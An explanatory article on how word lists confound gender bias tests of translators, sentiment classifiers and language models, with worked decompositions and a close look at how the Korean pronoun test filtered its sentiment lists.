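# Separating sentiment and occupation from gender in tests of gender bias

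## What does a gender bias test measure, and what can confound it?

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) defines gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment of people based on their gender. Programs that translate text, rate its sentiment or write it can show this bias because they learn from text that people wrote. To test for it, researchers give a program many short sentences and record how its output changes with the gender in the sentence, or which gender it supplies when the sentence gives none. They then turn the results into a bias score, which depends on both the program and the words the researchers chose for the sentences.

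### Templates and word lists

A template is a fixed sentence with a slot, such as "S/he is [word]", where "S/he" stands for a pronoun that leaves gender open, like *ő* in Hungarian or *kyay* in Korean. Researchers fill the slot with each word or phrase from a word list in turn, producing test sentences such as "S/he is kind", "S/he is lazy", "S/he is poor" and "S/he is an engineer".

The method is attractive because little besides the inserted word changes between sentences, so the word is the likely reason for any change in the system's output. It also takes little work. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) filled simple frames in 12 languages with 1,019 job titles from United States labour statistics and 21 adjectives, including "happy", "cruel" and "shy". *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho, Kim and colleagues,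 2019) used the same kind of frame for Korean but kept positive words, negative words and job titles in separate lists.

A template can change the meaning of the word placed in it. As Stańczak points out, Spanish has two verbs for "to be", and a template that uses *estar* tends to make the adjective describe a temporary state. In such a template, *bueno* ("good") can mean that a man looks attractive.

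### Two directions of testing

In a gender-open test, the sentence leaves gender unstated and the researchers record which gender the system chooses. The classic example is translation into English, where the gender-neutral Hungarian pronoun *ő* usually has to become "he" or "she". Text generators can be tested the same way. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) gives a language model an opening such as "I have a friend who is a firefighter" and measures how probable it is that the next words mark the friend as male, as female, or as neither. Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives each option's share for that job.

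In a gender-stated test, by contrast, researchers vary the stated gender and look at how the system's judgement or text changes. Their basic unit is the minimal pair, two inputs identical except for the gender they state. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 sentences from eleven templates, including pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The systems predicted how strong an emotion was on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pair, Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtracted the male sentence's score from the female sentence's score.

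Some studies test both directions on the same material. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, have a language model write short narratives about invented workers, each with a given job and level of education. In their "gender-given" setting, the prompt also states the worker's gender, and they compare the narratives about women with those about men. In their "gender-assumed" setting, the prompt omits the gender, and a second program uses names, titles and pronouns to infer which gender the model gave the worker.

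How a word list can affect the score depends on the direction of the test. In a minimal pair, both sentences contain "devastated", so the effect of its negative sentiment largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A gender-open test has no second sentence to subtract, so any associations the word has directly affect the choice of pronoun. Minimal pairs give only partial protection, though, because a system may treat "she is poor" and "he is poor" differently but "she is kind" and "he is kind" alike. The average over the list then depends on how many words of each sort it contains.

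### Reading a score that is not zero

The simplest gender-open score is the share of "he" minus the share of "she". Researchers usually read a positive value as a lean towards men and a negative one as a lean towards women. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) uses a signed score of this type. The model rates its guess about a person's gender on a scale where 4 is neutral, and the score combines the distance from 4 with the direction.

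An even split between genders is a debatable baseline for measuring bias. Prates and colleagues assume that a translator should reflect at most the inequality that exists in society, so they count male pronouns as bias only when their share exceeds that of men in the job. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, compare translations from Hungarian into English with the gender makeup of the workforce in both the source and the target country, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians perceive as masculine or feminine. Chen and colleagues leave the ideal behaviour for users of their test to define according to context.

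These baselines work for "engineer" but hardly for "kind", because official statistics don't record kindness by gender. "Poor" is in between, because poverty figures exist but depend on how poverty is defined. A list that mixes such words therefore has no single baseline for interpreting its total, except the even split that Prates and colleagues declined to assume.

Another complication is the male default, a system's tendency to choose "he" whatever the word. Researchers often attribute it to men being mentioned more in the training text. A translation system that produced "he" for every sentence would get the most extreme score possible without distinguishing between "kind" and "engineer". Cho and colleagues therefore separate bias caused by the volume of mentions from bias that reflects social prejudice about particular words. The second can offset the first in the overall count, because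 a stereotype that leads the system to choose "she" for some words makes the count look more balanced.

The baseline is less contentious for gender-stated tests. Kiritchenko and Mohammad start from the hypothesis that a system should give equal ratings to two sentences that differ only in the gender of the person mentioned, and they count a consistent difference as bias. They compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system and applied a statistical test with a strict threshold, so that a few stray differences would not count. The sign of a difference still needs careful interpretation, because higher scores for women give a positive number on both a joy scale and an anger scale, but few people would call a higher anger score favourable.

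### Polarity, valence, gender association and status

Polarity is whether a word or text is positive, negative or neutral in sentiment. "Kind" is positive, "lazy" is negative, and researchers commonly treat "engineer" as neutral. Valence is the same property on a graded scale, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Psychologists measure it by asking people to rate words. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 English words, each from about 33 people on average, with valence on a scale from 1 to 9.

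The same volunteers rated every word for gender association on a separate scale from 1 to 7, according to how far they connected it with masculine or feminine behaviour. Gender association in general is how much more often a word is used of, or expected of, one gender than the other. Ratings capture the expectation. For usage, researchers count words in text, and one common measure is pointwise mutual information:

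PMI(gender, word) = log [ p(gender, word) / ( p(gender) × p(word) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the gender occur together, and the bottom is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 descriptions of people, half of them women, and "kind" appears in 40. If 20 of those 40 describe women, the fraction is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.04) = 1 and its logarithm is 0, which means there is no association. If 30 describe women, the fraction rises to 1.5 and the logarithm is positive. The calculation doesn't use the word's pleasantness, so valence and gender association are separate measurements, even if they are correlated in a given language. Scott and colleagues offer their norms partly so that experimenters can hold constant the word properties they are not studying.

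A status term is a word that places a person in a social rank, such as "doctor", "unemployed", "rich" or "uneducated". This category overlaps with the others. For example, "engineer" may be neutral in polarity, but it still suggests something about a person's education and probable income.

### Sentiment and regard

Rank also complicates the scoring of whole sentences. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term regard for how favourably a text presents a person socially, as distinct from how pleasant the text sounds. In the paper's example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", XYZ stands for a member of some social group. The sentiment is positive because the friend is happy, but the regard for XYZ is negative.

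Sentiment and regard differ partly because of how sentiment tools work. VADER, the main one that Sheng and colleagues used, looks up ratings for individual words and combines them using rules about context. It scores the word "happy" without identifying who is happy. Measuring regard requires identifying a target and knowing what people think of the target's occupation or conduct.

Sheng and colleagues told their human annotators that working as a doctor counts as positive regard, while working as a waitress has no clear effect on regard. Being murdered by a neighbour also has no clear effect, although the sentence is negative, because the event reveals nothing about the victim's character. Being fired usually lowers regard, but being laid off usually suggests circumstances beyond the person's control. The researchers replaced words like "the woman" with "XYZ" so that the annotators' views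 of the group would not influence their labels.

Sentiment scores are poorly suited to sentences about jobs because, as Sheng and colleagues observe, writers usually word these sentences neutrally even though society ranks the jobs high or low. Gadhia and colleagues score their narratives on both sentiment and how favourably they portray the subject, because a text can be warm in tone and still put its subject in an unfavourable role.

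### Confounds, and the trouble with "poor"

A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under test and also affects the score. The idea comes from medicine, and *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives an example that applies here too. Suppose that people with high exposure to some substance also tend to smoke more. If they fall ill more often, smoking may explain part or all of the difference, but in a study that ignores smoking, the whole difference will appear to come from the substance.

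Suppose a researcher is testing whether a translator links positive words with women and negative words with men. The translator returns "she is kind" and "he is poor". This fits the hypothesis, but "kind" and "poor" differ in many ways besides sentiment.

| Word | Polarity | What it describes | Social rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | positive | how a person treats others | none implied |
| lazy | negative | how much effort a person makes | none implied directly |
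| poor | negative | how much money a person has | low |
| engineer | usually treated as neutral | what a person does for a living | fairly high |

"Kind" praises a person's conduct, while "poor" describes a circumstance and, as with the laid-off worker, need not lower anyone's regard for the person. "Poor" also brings in prejudice about class. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) studies hostility to poor people, or aporophobia, as a form of bias in itself, and *SocioEval* (2026) tests language models for class bias, including in judgments of trustworthiness and criminality, without relying on gender. So the "he" in "he is poor" might come from the word's negative polarity, ideas about who earns the money, ideas about class, or the male default.

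Replacing "rich" with its opposite, "poor", changes both sentiment and social rank, so comparing the two words cannot show which change affected the pronoun. "Kind" and "lazy" make a better comparison because neither names a rank, although each may carry its own gender stereotype.

Researchers can deal with a confound through matching or restriction when designing a study, and through stratification (analysing subgroups separately) or statistical adjustment afterwards (D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues, 2024, *Common mistakes in biostatistics*). All four methods have counterparts in bias testing. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses restriction. Its prompts for text generators are the openings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women, limited to actors and actresses so that differences between male and female professions would not be mistaken for differences of gender. Cho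 and colleagues used a form of stratification when they kept positive words, negative words and jobs in separate lists, and restriction when they removed words for wealth or status from the sentiment lists.

The template can also be a confound. Chen and colleagues discuss a test sentence from an earlier benchmark that begins with "She" and mentions a "boys club". If a model completes it with "herself", the cause may be the opening pronoun rather than the traits in the sentence. To avoid this, they choose jobs and templates independently, put every job into every template and average the results. This breaks the link between a word and the sentence around it, but it cannot separate two properties of the same word. For example, "poor" means a lack of money in all fifty of their templates.

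D'Arrigo and colleagues distinguish confounders from mediators, the factors through which a cause produces its effect. A factor that varies with gender may be a mediator rather than a confounder, and controlling for a mediator can remove the bias that a test was meant to find.

### What people do with the scores

A muddled word list can do harm because people use bias scores to rank systems, not just to show that a system is imperfect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) compares models from six companies on several safety tests. One of these, BBQ, uses questions to detect biased choices about social groups, and the six accuracies range from 0.93 to 0.99. BBQ is not a word-list test, but using scores to compare systems is typical, and when the gaps are this small, the choice of test items could plausibly change the order.

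Developers also run the same test before and after a fix to judge whether it worked. If a company retrains its translator to balance pronouns for job titles but not for adjectives, a word list made up mostly of jobs will show a large improvement, while a list of character traits may show none. Both results are accurate for their own lists, but neither supports a claim about gender bias in general. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) notes that almost every bias metric relies on hand-picked words, and cites work by Antoniak and Mimno in which different word lists led to different conclusions.

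*BiAxisBias* (2026) says that validity concerns how people interpret a score, not merely whether a test gives the same score twice. A list that mixes "kind", "lazy", "poor" and "engineer" can return an identical score on every run, and the researcher will still not know which of the words' properties produced it.

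## Why can a list of sentiment words and job titles produce a gender score by itself?

Writers use some words mostly about women and others mostly about men, so a word list can be more associated with one gender before a researcher runs any system. The effect on the score depends on which gender the words are associated with and how many of each kind the list contains.

### Adjectives in 3.5 million books

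Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, measured which adjectives and verbs writers attach to nouns for men and women, such as "king", "queen", "son" and "waitress". They used 3.5 million digitised books, about 11 billion words, in which other researchers had already used a parser to mark the grammatical links between words. With those links, they could count "beautiful" towards "woman" only where it describes the woman, not her house.

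Raw counts would mislead, because nouns for men appear about twice as often in the books as nouns for women (62.7 million times against 30.2 million). Hoyle and colleagues therefore start from how common each adjective is overall and estimate how much a noun's gender raises that frequency. They also want to separate positive uses from negative ones, but the books carry no sentiment labels. Their model treats sentiment as a hidden variable and infers it together with the choice of words:

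p(adjective, noun, sentiment) = p(noun) × p(sentiment | noun) × p(adjective | sentiment, noun)

The model generates a noun, then a sentiment for that noun, then an adjective based on both. A sentiment dictionary keeps the model's hidden sentiment categories close to what people would call positive, negative and neutral. Without the sentiment step and some constraints on the estimates, the model would rank adjectives exactly as pointwise mutual information does.

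These are some of the adjectives with the strongest leans:

| | Used of women | Used of men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | pretty, beautiful, lovely, charming | faithful, responsible, brave, loyal |
| Negative | ugly, hysterical, unhappy, unmarried | violent, stupid, brutal, dishonest |

To check the pattern, the researchers looked up the 200 adjectives most strongly associated with each combination of gender and sentiment in a resource that sorts adjectives into thirteen senses, such as body, feeling and behaviour. The adjectives for women were more often about bodies and emotions. Among positive adjectives, those for women often described their bodies, while those for men often described their behaviour.

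Overall, the adjectives for women were not significantly more positive or more negative than those for men. The only significant difference in sentiment was that men's adjectives were more often neutral.

Whether a list of positive words leans towards women or men depends on which words the researcher chooses. A list of words like "pretty" and "lovely" leans towards women, while a list of words like "brave" and "loyal" leans towards men. Both lists would pass a check that every word is positive.

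The model's results agree only partly with what people say about the same words. Hoyle and colleagues compared them with 63 adjectives that an earlier study had labelled as stereotypes of men or women, and found a rank correlation of 0.59. For a larger set of 300 adjectives with graded ratings, the correlation was 0.33. Part of the disagreement comes from what writers choose to mention. In the books, writers call only men "effeminate", although people judge the word to be highly feminine. Hoyle and colleagues also merged books from all periods and genres, so their word lists don't predict the associations of a system that learned from recent web pages.

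### Adjectives for people in the same job

Some of the difference in the books probably comes from the occupations of the men and women in them. The adjectives that lean towards men include "financial", "priestly" and "feudal". *Wikigender* (Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés, 2022) reduced this problem by balancing occupations. It started with 1.38 million biographies from the English Wikipedia, of which 16.6% were about women. Men outnumbered women in every field except modelling, which had five women for each man. Keeping equal numbers of women and men within each occupation left 187,698 biographies.

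They trained a simple statistical model to predict a person's gender using only which of 114 common adjectives appeared in the article's opening overview. Its accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 50% for chance, and barely changed when they repeated the test 50 times with fresh samples. When they added nouns, accuracy rose to 62.9%. Adjectives alone are thus a weak but consistent clue to a person's gender once occupation is balanced.

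The five adjectives that pointed most strongly to a woman were "beautiful", "profit", "cross", "creative" and "romantic". The dictionary the researchers used rates four of these as positive and most as strongly subjective. For men the five were "offensive", "certain", "hard", "defensive" and "diplomatic", and the dictionary rates three of these as negative and all as weakly subjective. These ratings may not show that Wikipedia describes women in warmer terms, because "offensive" and "defensive" probably come from sports positions rather than criticism, and "profit" and "cross" may well come from "non-profit" and "cross-country". A dictionary that scores words one at a time would record a player's position as a negative trait. Across all the biographies, the mix of positive, negative and neutral adjectives was very similar for women and men, which fits the finding from the books.

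Reviews of university teachers come closer to holding the job fixed, because everyone reviewed is a teacher. Nikolakaki, Lai and Terzi (2020), in *A Multi-aspect Analysis of Gender Bias on Online Student Evaluations*, collected 18.5 million reviews of about 859,000 professors from Rate My Professors. They used VADER to pick the 20 most positive and 20 most negative of the adjectives that students used often. For each group, they fitted a regression to predict a professor's gender from how many times each adjective appears in the reviews. A coefficient above zero means that more uses of the word predict a woman, with the other 19 words held constant.

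| | Points to a woman | Points to a man |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | wonderful (0.36), amazing (0.20), beautiful (0.12) | great (−0.50), brilliant (−0.16), awesome (−0.09) |
| Negative | rude (0.16), unprofessional (0.07) | arrogant (−0.33), bad (−0.13) |

The six positive words in the table are all among the most positive that students commonly use, but some lean towards women and others towards men. These leans also changed over the two decades. "Wonderful" became less strongly associated with women, "amazing" became more so, and "brilliant" lost much of its lean towards men. A word list balanced against text from 2003 may therefore be unbalanced against text from 2019.

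### Are pleasant words feminine?

Social psychologists have a reason to expect positive words to lean towards women. People tend to evaluate women more positively than men overall, a tendency Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic called "women are wonderful". In *Catching Up with Wonderful Women*, Krys, Capaldi and colleagues (2018) looked for it in 44 cultures without asking anyone about gender. They used data from 4,519 students who had rated photographs of four men and four women for honesty and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. Women averaged 4.69 and men 4.59, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small.

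The effect also varied by place. In the ten least gender-equal societies it was 0.32 standard deviations, while in the ten most equal it was 0.05 and not clearly distinguishable from zero. Most of the difference arose because students in more equal societies rated men more favourably. The study used faces rather than words, but if attitudes like these shape how people write, a list of positive words could lean more towards one gender in one language than in its translation into another.

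*Stereotypically thinking*, a set of word ratings for Polish and English, provides more direct evidence. For the English nouns, a word's valence significantly but modestly predicted how feminine people rated it. Each extra point of valence was associated with a 0.09-point increase in rated femininity, whereas stereotypically feminine words scored 2.77 points higher than stereotypically masculine ones.

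A generally favourable view of women also doesn't extend to every kind of praise. Koenig et al. (2011), in *Are leader stereotypes masculine?*, observe that people regard women as the nicer and kinder sex, but that women often face discrimination at work. Words for kindness and care tend to lean towards women, and words for competence and dominance towards men, but all of them are labelled "positive" in a sentiment dictionary. Which gender a positive list leans towards may therefore depend more on its share of warm words than on its positivity, especially as the books and the biographies showed no overall gap in sentiment.

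### Job titles and prestige

Job titles have a stronger gender lean. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured it with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. The paper compared each job title's distance from words for women with its distance from words for men. In an embedding trained on Google News, women's share of each job in the United States accounted for 46% of the variation in lean between titles. Jobs with roughly equal numbers of women and men had almost no lean.

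The gender lean of job titles in the embedding matched people's stereotypes even more closely than it matched employment. When Garg and colleagues put women's share of each job and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job is into one regression, only the ratings still predicted the lean. In embeddings from twentieth-century American text, job titles as a whole were closer to words for men, although the gap narrowed between the 1950s and the 1990s. A list with many job titles can therefore lean male even if every adjective on it is neutral.

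Research on gender and prestige gives mixed results, so a job title's prestige may not reliably predict its gender lean. *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work* (Jiang, 2025) reviews surveys that found higher prestige for male-typed jobs, others that found no difference, and others that found a curved relationship. In the last group, the German study *Gender composition and the symbolic value of occupations* found that people rated both mostly male and mostly female jobs above mixed ones when pay and educational requirements were held constant. *Gender and Occupational Status* (Eareckson and Heilman, 2023) found that male-dominated jobs pay more but have lower perceived prestige.

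One explanation is that a single prestige rating combines an occupation's power with its moral standing, which Jiang separates. People tend to link power with men and moral worth with women, so the two links can cancel out in a combined rating and make prestige look unrelated to gender. *The Multidimensional Structure of Occupational Status*, a conference paper from August 2026, also attributes the mixed findings to one-dimensional ratings. In Jiang's text data, nurses rank well on morality but not on power, while the reverse is true of "agent".

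Jiang tracked occupations through 127 billion words of American English from 1900 to 2019 to see what happens when the gender typing of a job changes. When a job title moved closer to words for women, it tended to lose general prestige and perceived power but not moral standing. The losses were largest in lower- and middle-wage jobs. Most high-wage occupations kept their male stereotype even as more women entered them.

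Text alone can't rule out that the work itself changed at the same time. Hart addressed this in *Are Occupations Associated with Women Devalued?* with an experiment that varied how the same occupation was described to different people. Participants put a lower monetary value on a job when it was described as mostly female and needing communal traits than when it was described as mostly male and needing assertive ones. Changing only one of these features had a modest effect. A job title therefore brings both a gender stereotype and a social rank into a test, and the two can influence each other.

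### How the mix of words enters a gender-open score

In a gender-open test, the share of "she" for the whole list is a weighted average. If w is the fraction of the list that belongs to a class of words, and r is the fraction of that class for which the system chooses "she", then

share of "she" = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

with one term for each class. The rates come partly from the system, but the weights come entirely from the researcher.

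Suppose two researchers test the same translator with lists of 100 words each, and the translator always answers with "he" or "she". These invented numbers show what they might find:

| Class | List A: share of words | List A: "she" | List B: share of words | List B: "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive traits | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| negative traits | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| job titles | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
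| whole list | 100% | 41% | 100% | 22% |

For list A the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. For list B it is 0.22. On the usual score, "he" minus "she", the same translator gets 18 points with the first researcher's list and 56 with the second's.

The 19-point gap in the share of "she" has two sources. List A has more positive traits and fewer job titles, which is a difference of composition. Its positive words also attract "she" more often than list B's do, which is a difference within a class. This formula separates them:

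gap = Σ (w_A − w_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) × (w_A + w_B)/2

The first sum is the composition part. Positive traits contribute 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and job titles contribute −0.30 × 0.10 = −0.03, for a total of 0.12, or 12 points. The second sum is the within-class part. Only the positive traits differ, contributing 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, or 7 points.

Economists and sociologists use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study gaps between groups of people. *Who feels prestigious?* applies it to how men and women rate the prestige of their own jobs. Men rated their jobs modestly higher, and structural factors such as wages accounted for most of the gap in absolute prestige.

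The split is useful, but it depends on the weights. The formula above weights each change by the average of the two lists. If a researcher used list A's rates for the composition part instead, that part would be 15 points and the within-class part 4. With list B's rates, the two parts would be 9 and 10 points. All three versions add up to 19, so a researcher who reports a split has to say which weights it uses.

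The split also depends on how finely the researcher divides the words. Suppose half of list A's positive words describe appearance and get "she" 80% of the time. The other half describe conduct and get "she" 40% of the time, as do all the positive words on list B. If the researcher treats appearance and conduct as separate classes, the within-class part falls to zero and composition accounts for all 19 points. The contrast between "beautiful" and "brave" in Hoyle and colleagues' books suggests that this could realistically happen with any list that treats "positive" as one class.

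### Leaving occupation out of a gender-stated test

Gender-stated tests have a similar problem when the texts about women and men describe different jobs. This is likely whenever researchers collect real texts or let a model invent characters, because women and men hold such different mixes of jobs. Pew Research Center counts 28 professional occupations in the United States in which women were the majority in 1980. In 2023, women still made up 80% of the workers in them.

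Suppose a classifier rates how favourable a text is, and its rating depends on two things:

rating = a + b × woman + c × job

Here "woman" is 1 for a text about a woman and 0 for a text about a man, and "job" is 1 for a high-status occupation and 0 for any other. The number b is the effect of gender that the researcher wants to measure, and c is the effect of the job. Let p_W and p_M be the fractions of the women's and the men's texts that have a high-status job. The average rating is then a + b + c × p_W for women and a + c × p_M for men. Subtracting one from the other gives

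observed difference = b + c × (p_W − p_M)

The second term is the error from leaving out occupation. It equals the job's effect on the rating times the difference in job mix. With more than two kinds of job, each kind has its own such term.

For example, suppose the classifier ignores gender, so b is 0, but adds 20 points on a 100-point scale for a high-status job. If 30% of the women's texts and 60% of the men's mention such a job, the observed difference is 20 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −6. The classifier seems to score women 6 points lower for their gender, but it is responding only to their jobs. The error is zero if the classifier adds no points for these jobs or if both groups' texts mention them equally often, so it helps to balance occupations as Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés did.

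However, if a text generator wrote those texts itself and gave the better jobs to men, occupation would be a mediator rather than a confounder, and a researcher might not want to subtract the −6.

### False zeros and reversed comparisons

The same formula can produce a score of zero even when the classifier is biased. If the classifier in the example favoured women by 6 points within each kind of job, the job mix would cancel those 6 points and the researcher would observe no difference.

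Gender-open scores can cancel in the same way. If a list has equal numbers of trait words and job titles, and a system chooses "she" for 80% of the traits and 20% of the jobs, the overall share of "she" is 50%. By the usual score the system is unbiased, even though it mostly assigns traits to women and jobs to men.

Nikolakaki and colleagues found a real case in the tags that students attach to their reviews of professors. Across all professors on the site, the tag "amazing lectures" had almost no connection with gender, but within individual departments it was associated with women in chemistry (0.21) and psychology (0.17), and with men in computer science (−0.24) and English (−0.15).

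Pooling can do more than hide a difference, because it can also reverse one. The same study estimated professors' overall ratings by department, on a scale from 1 to 5, for people with average values on course difficulty and two other factors. The figures for engineering and education are these:

| Department | Men's rating | Women's rating | Women's share of professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 3.53 | 3.33 | 16% |
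| Education | 3.98 | 3.79 | 68% |

Students rate women about 0.2 points lower than men in both departments. But when the roughly 10,500 engineering professors and 9,700 education professors are combined, women average 3.69 and men 3.64. Women average higher because 80% of them are in education, where students give everyone higher ratings, while only 26% of the men are. In the formula, b is about −0.19, the effect of being in education is about 0.45, and the difference between the shares of women and men in education is 0.54. The error is the product of the last two, about +0.24, which is larger in size than b and so makes the combined gap positive.

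The mix of words can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose translator X chooses "she" for 40% of traits and 10% of jobs, while translator Y chooses it for 50% of traits and 20% of jobs. Y is closer to an even split on both. But if one team tests X on 80 traits and 20 jobs, and another tests Y on 20 traits and 80 jobs, X scores 34% and Y scores 26%, so X looks more balanced.

This reversal can't happen if both translators are tested on the same list and every answer is counted, because the weights are then equal. The weights may still differ, however, if the researchers discard sentences in which a translator used neither pronoun. A translator that often writes "they" for job titles would lose many of its job sentences, so its remaining sentences would have a different mix from the other translator's.

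### What crossing words with genders cancels

In minimal pairs, every word appears in a sentence about a woman and in one about a man. The job mix is therefore the same for both genders, so p_W − p_M is zero and the error from leaving out occupation disappears.

Crossing doesn't remove an interaction, which is an effect that depends on the combination of word and gender. To see why, write the rating of a sentence as

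rating = a + b × woman + c_word + d_word × woman

where c_word is the word's effect for either gender and d_word is the extra effect it has when the sentence is about a woman. For one minimal pair, the difference is b + d_word. The word's own effect has gone, but the interaction is still there. Over the whole list, the average difference is b plus the average of d_word, and that average depends on which words the researcher chose.

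If a system has no general preference for either gender, b is 0. Such a system might still rate "she is kind" and similar sentences 5 points above their male versions, and "she is assertive" and similar sentences 10 points below theirs. A list with equal numbers of both kinds of word then gives a score of −2.5, which a researcher would report as a bias against women. If two thirds of the words are like "kind", the score is 0, and the researcher would report no bias. If four fifths are, the score is +2, a bias in women's favour. The results differ even though all three lists use perfect minimal pairs.

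There is good reason to expect interactions like this, because people's judgements contain them. Eagly and Karau, in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, argue that people judge the behaviour expected of a leader less favourably when a woman carries it out. Valentino (2017), in *How the “prestige penalty” keeps us from crossing gender lines*, describes a loss of social standing for women who do "men's work" and for men who do "women's work". On this account, "nurse" should lower a man's standing and "engineer" a woman's, so a list with equal numbers of such jobs could average to zero even if every pair showed a penalty.

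Language models can also favour women in some cases and disfavour them in others within a single test. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) swapped the gender of people in accounts of conflicts and asked four models who was to blame. The swap changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Most of the changes favoured women, but some went against them. The study's net score is the percentage of verdicts that changed in women's favour minus the percentage that changed against them. A model with 5% in favour and none against would therefore get the same score as a model with 12% in favour and 7% against. Reporting the total share of changed verdicts alongside the net score would distinguish the two models.

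A gender-open test doesn't state a gender, so researchers can't cross gender with the words. They can instead report each class of words separately, or give each class a fixed weight that they announce in advance. Either way, they first have to decide which class a word such as "poor" or "beautiful" belongs to.

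## How were appearance, wealth, disability and status words removed from the Korean test?

Cho and colleagues left words like "poor" and "beautiful" out of their sentiment lists, reasoning that labelling such words positive or negative might express a prejudice.

### Korean pronouns that leave gender open

Korean suits a gender-open test because it has no grammatical gender, so an adjective keeps the same form whether it describes a woman or a man. It has gendered pronouns, *ku* ("he") and *kunye* ("she"), but speakers can avoid them by using words such as *kyay*, a contraction of a phrase meaning "the child". *Kyay* refers informally to someone outside the conversation whom the speaker and listener both know and who is no older than the speaker. For formal sentences, Cho and colleagues used *ku salam*, "the person".

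Korean speakers often omit the pronoun. Prates and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving Korean out of their study. A sentence without a pronoun depends on context to show whom it describes, and a template has no context. Cho and colleagues solved this problem by putting *kyay* or *ku salam* in every sentence. They also attached a topic marker to the pronoun, so that the inserted word clearly describes that person. The basic template is *kyay-nun [word]-hay*, "S/he is [word]".

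They recommend that a translator use a neutral expression such as "the person", or choose each gender about equally often. This makes sense only if the sentence contains almost no information about gender. They contrast this with a Korean sentence saying that someone is menstruating, which Google Translate rendered as "He's on a period". An even split would be wrong there, so a word list for this kind of test shouldn't include words that settle the person's gender.

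### The dictionary behind the sentiment lists

The candidates came from the KNU Korean Sentiment Lexicon, which 박 (Park), 나 (Na) and colleagues built from the definitions in a standard Korean dictionary (*Bi-LSTM 기반의 한국어 감성사전 구축 방안*, 2018). Three people labelled definitions as positive, negative or neutral, and dropped any they still disagreed on after discussion. A neural network trained on 5,544 labelled definitions then classified another 304,450. The researchers picked words and phrases from the definitions by hand, and three voters judged how positive or negative each one was. The researchers also added items from other word lists, internet slang and emoticons.

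The result has 14,843 entries, of which 9,826 are negative, 4,863 positive and 154 neutral. More than half are two-word expressions. The dictionary is meant for estimating the sentiment of texts such as product reviews, where it is reasonable to score "poverty" at −2 and "cute" at +2, the ends of its scale. But in a test about people, the same labels would make being poor a bad quality and being cute a good one.

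Cho and colleagues reduced this dictionary to 124 positive and 200 negative items, about 2% of the original. Some of the removed entries were near-duplicates, because the dictionary lists forms such as "lonely" and "become lonely" separately and they kept only the roots of words. The final lists include single words and phrases, such as a positive phrase meaning roughly "be good in manner" and a negative phrase that describes speaking harshly without restraint.

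### Two questions about each word

Three native speakers of Korean first judged whether each word belonged in the positive or negative category, and Cho and colleagues kept only the words on which all three agreed.

Requiring all three speakers to agree removes doubtful words much more often than clear ones. If each speaker independently accepted a doubtful word 70% of the time, all three would accept it only 34% of the time (0.7³). If each accepted a clear word 98% of the time, all three would accept it 94% of the time. The final lists should therefore consist mostly of words with obvious sentiment.

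The second question was "does it incorporate any prejudice if categorized into positive or negative?" It concerns the label rather than the word. There may be nothing wrong with the sentence "S/he is poor", but a researcher who puts "poor" on a list of negative words has treated poverty as a fault. On this ground, Cho and colleagues removed six categories:

| Category | Their examples | What a positive or negative label would imply |
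|---|---|---|
| appearance | pretty, tall | some faces and bodies are better than others |
| wealth | rich, poor | having money is a merit and lacking it a fault |
| sexual orientation | homosexual | an orientation is good or bad in itself |
| disability | challenged | a disability makes someone a lesser person |
| academic background | uneducated | a person's worth depends on schooling |
| occupation or status | doctor, unemployed | a person's worth depends on work |

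Cho and colleagues give an ethical reason for removing the words. They don't argue that "rich" or "tall" would distort the gender score. A separate statistical argument, based on how each word's associations affect the score, supports many of the same removals.

But the two arguments can lead to different decisions about a word. A word for a disability might have no gender association and so do little harm to the score, but it would still be excluded on ethical grounds. "Brave" is positive and raises no ethical problem, but writers used it mostly to describe men in the digitised books. In their abstract, Cho and colleagues describe their terms as "gender-independent or at least not biased to one side severely", but neither of the two questions is about gender.

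### What each category would do to the score

**Appearance.** A translator would probably choose "she" for "pretty", and the lists are short enough that a few such words could change the result. Suppose a translator chooses "she" for 20% of the 124 positive words. If 12 of them were replaced with appearance words for which it always chooses "she", the share of "she" would rise to 28%, even though it would still choose "she" for 20% of the words that praise conduct.

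"Tall" causes a different problem because men are taller than women on average. "He is tall" may therefore be a reasonable guess rather than a stereotype, so an even split is no longer the obvious target.

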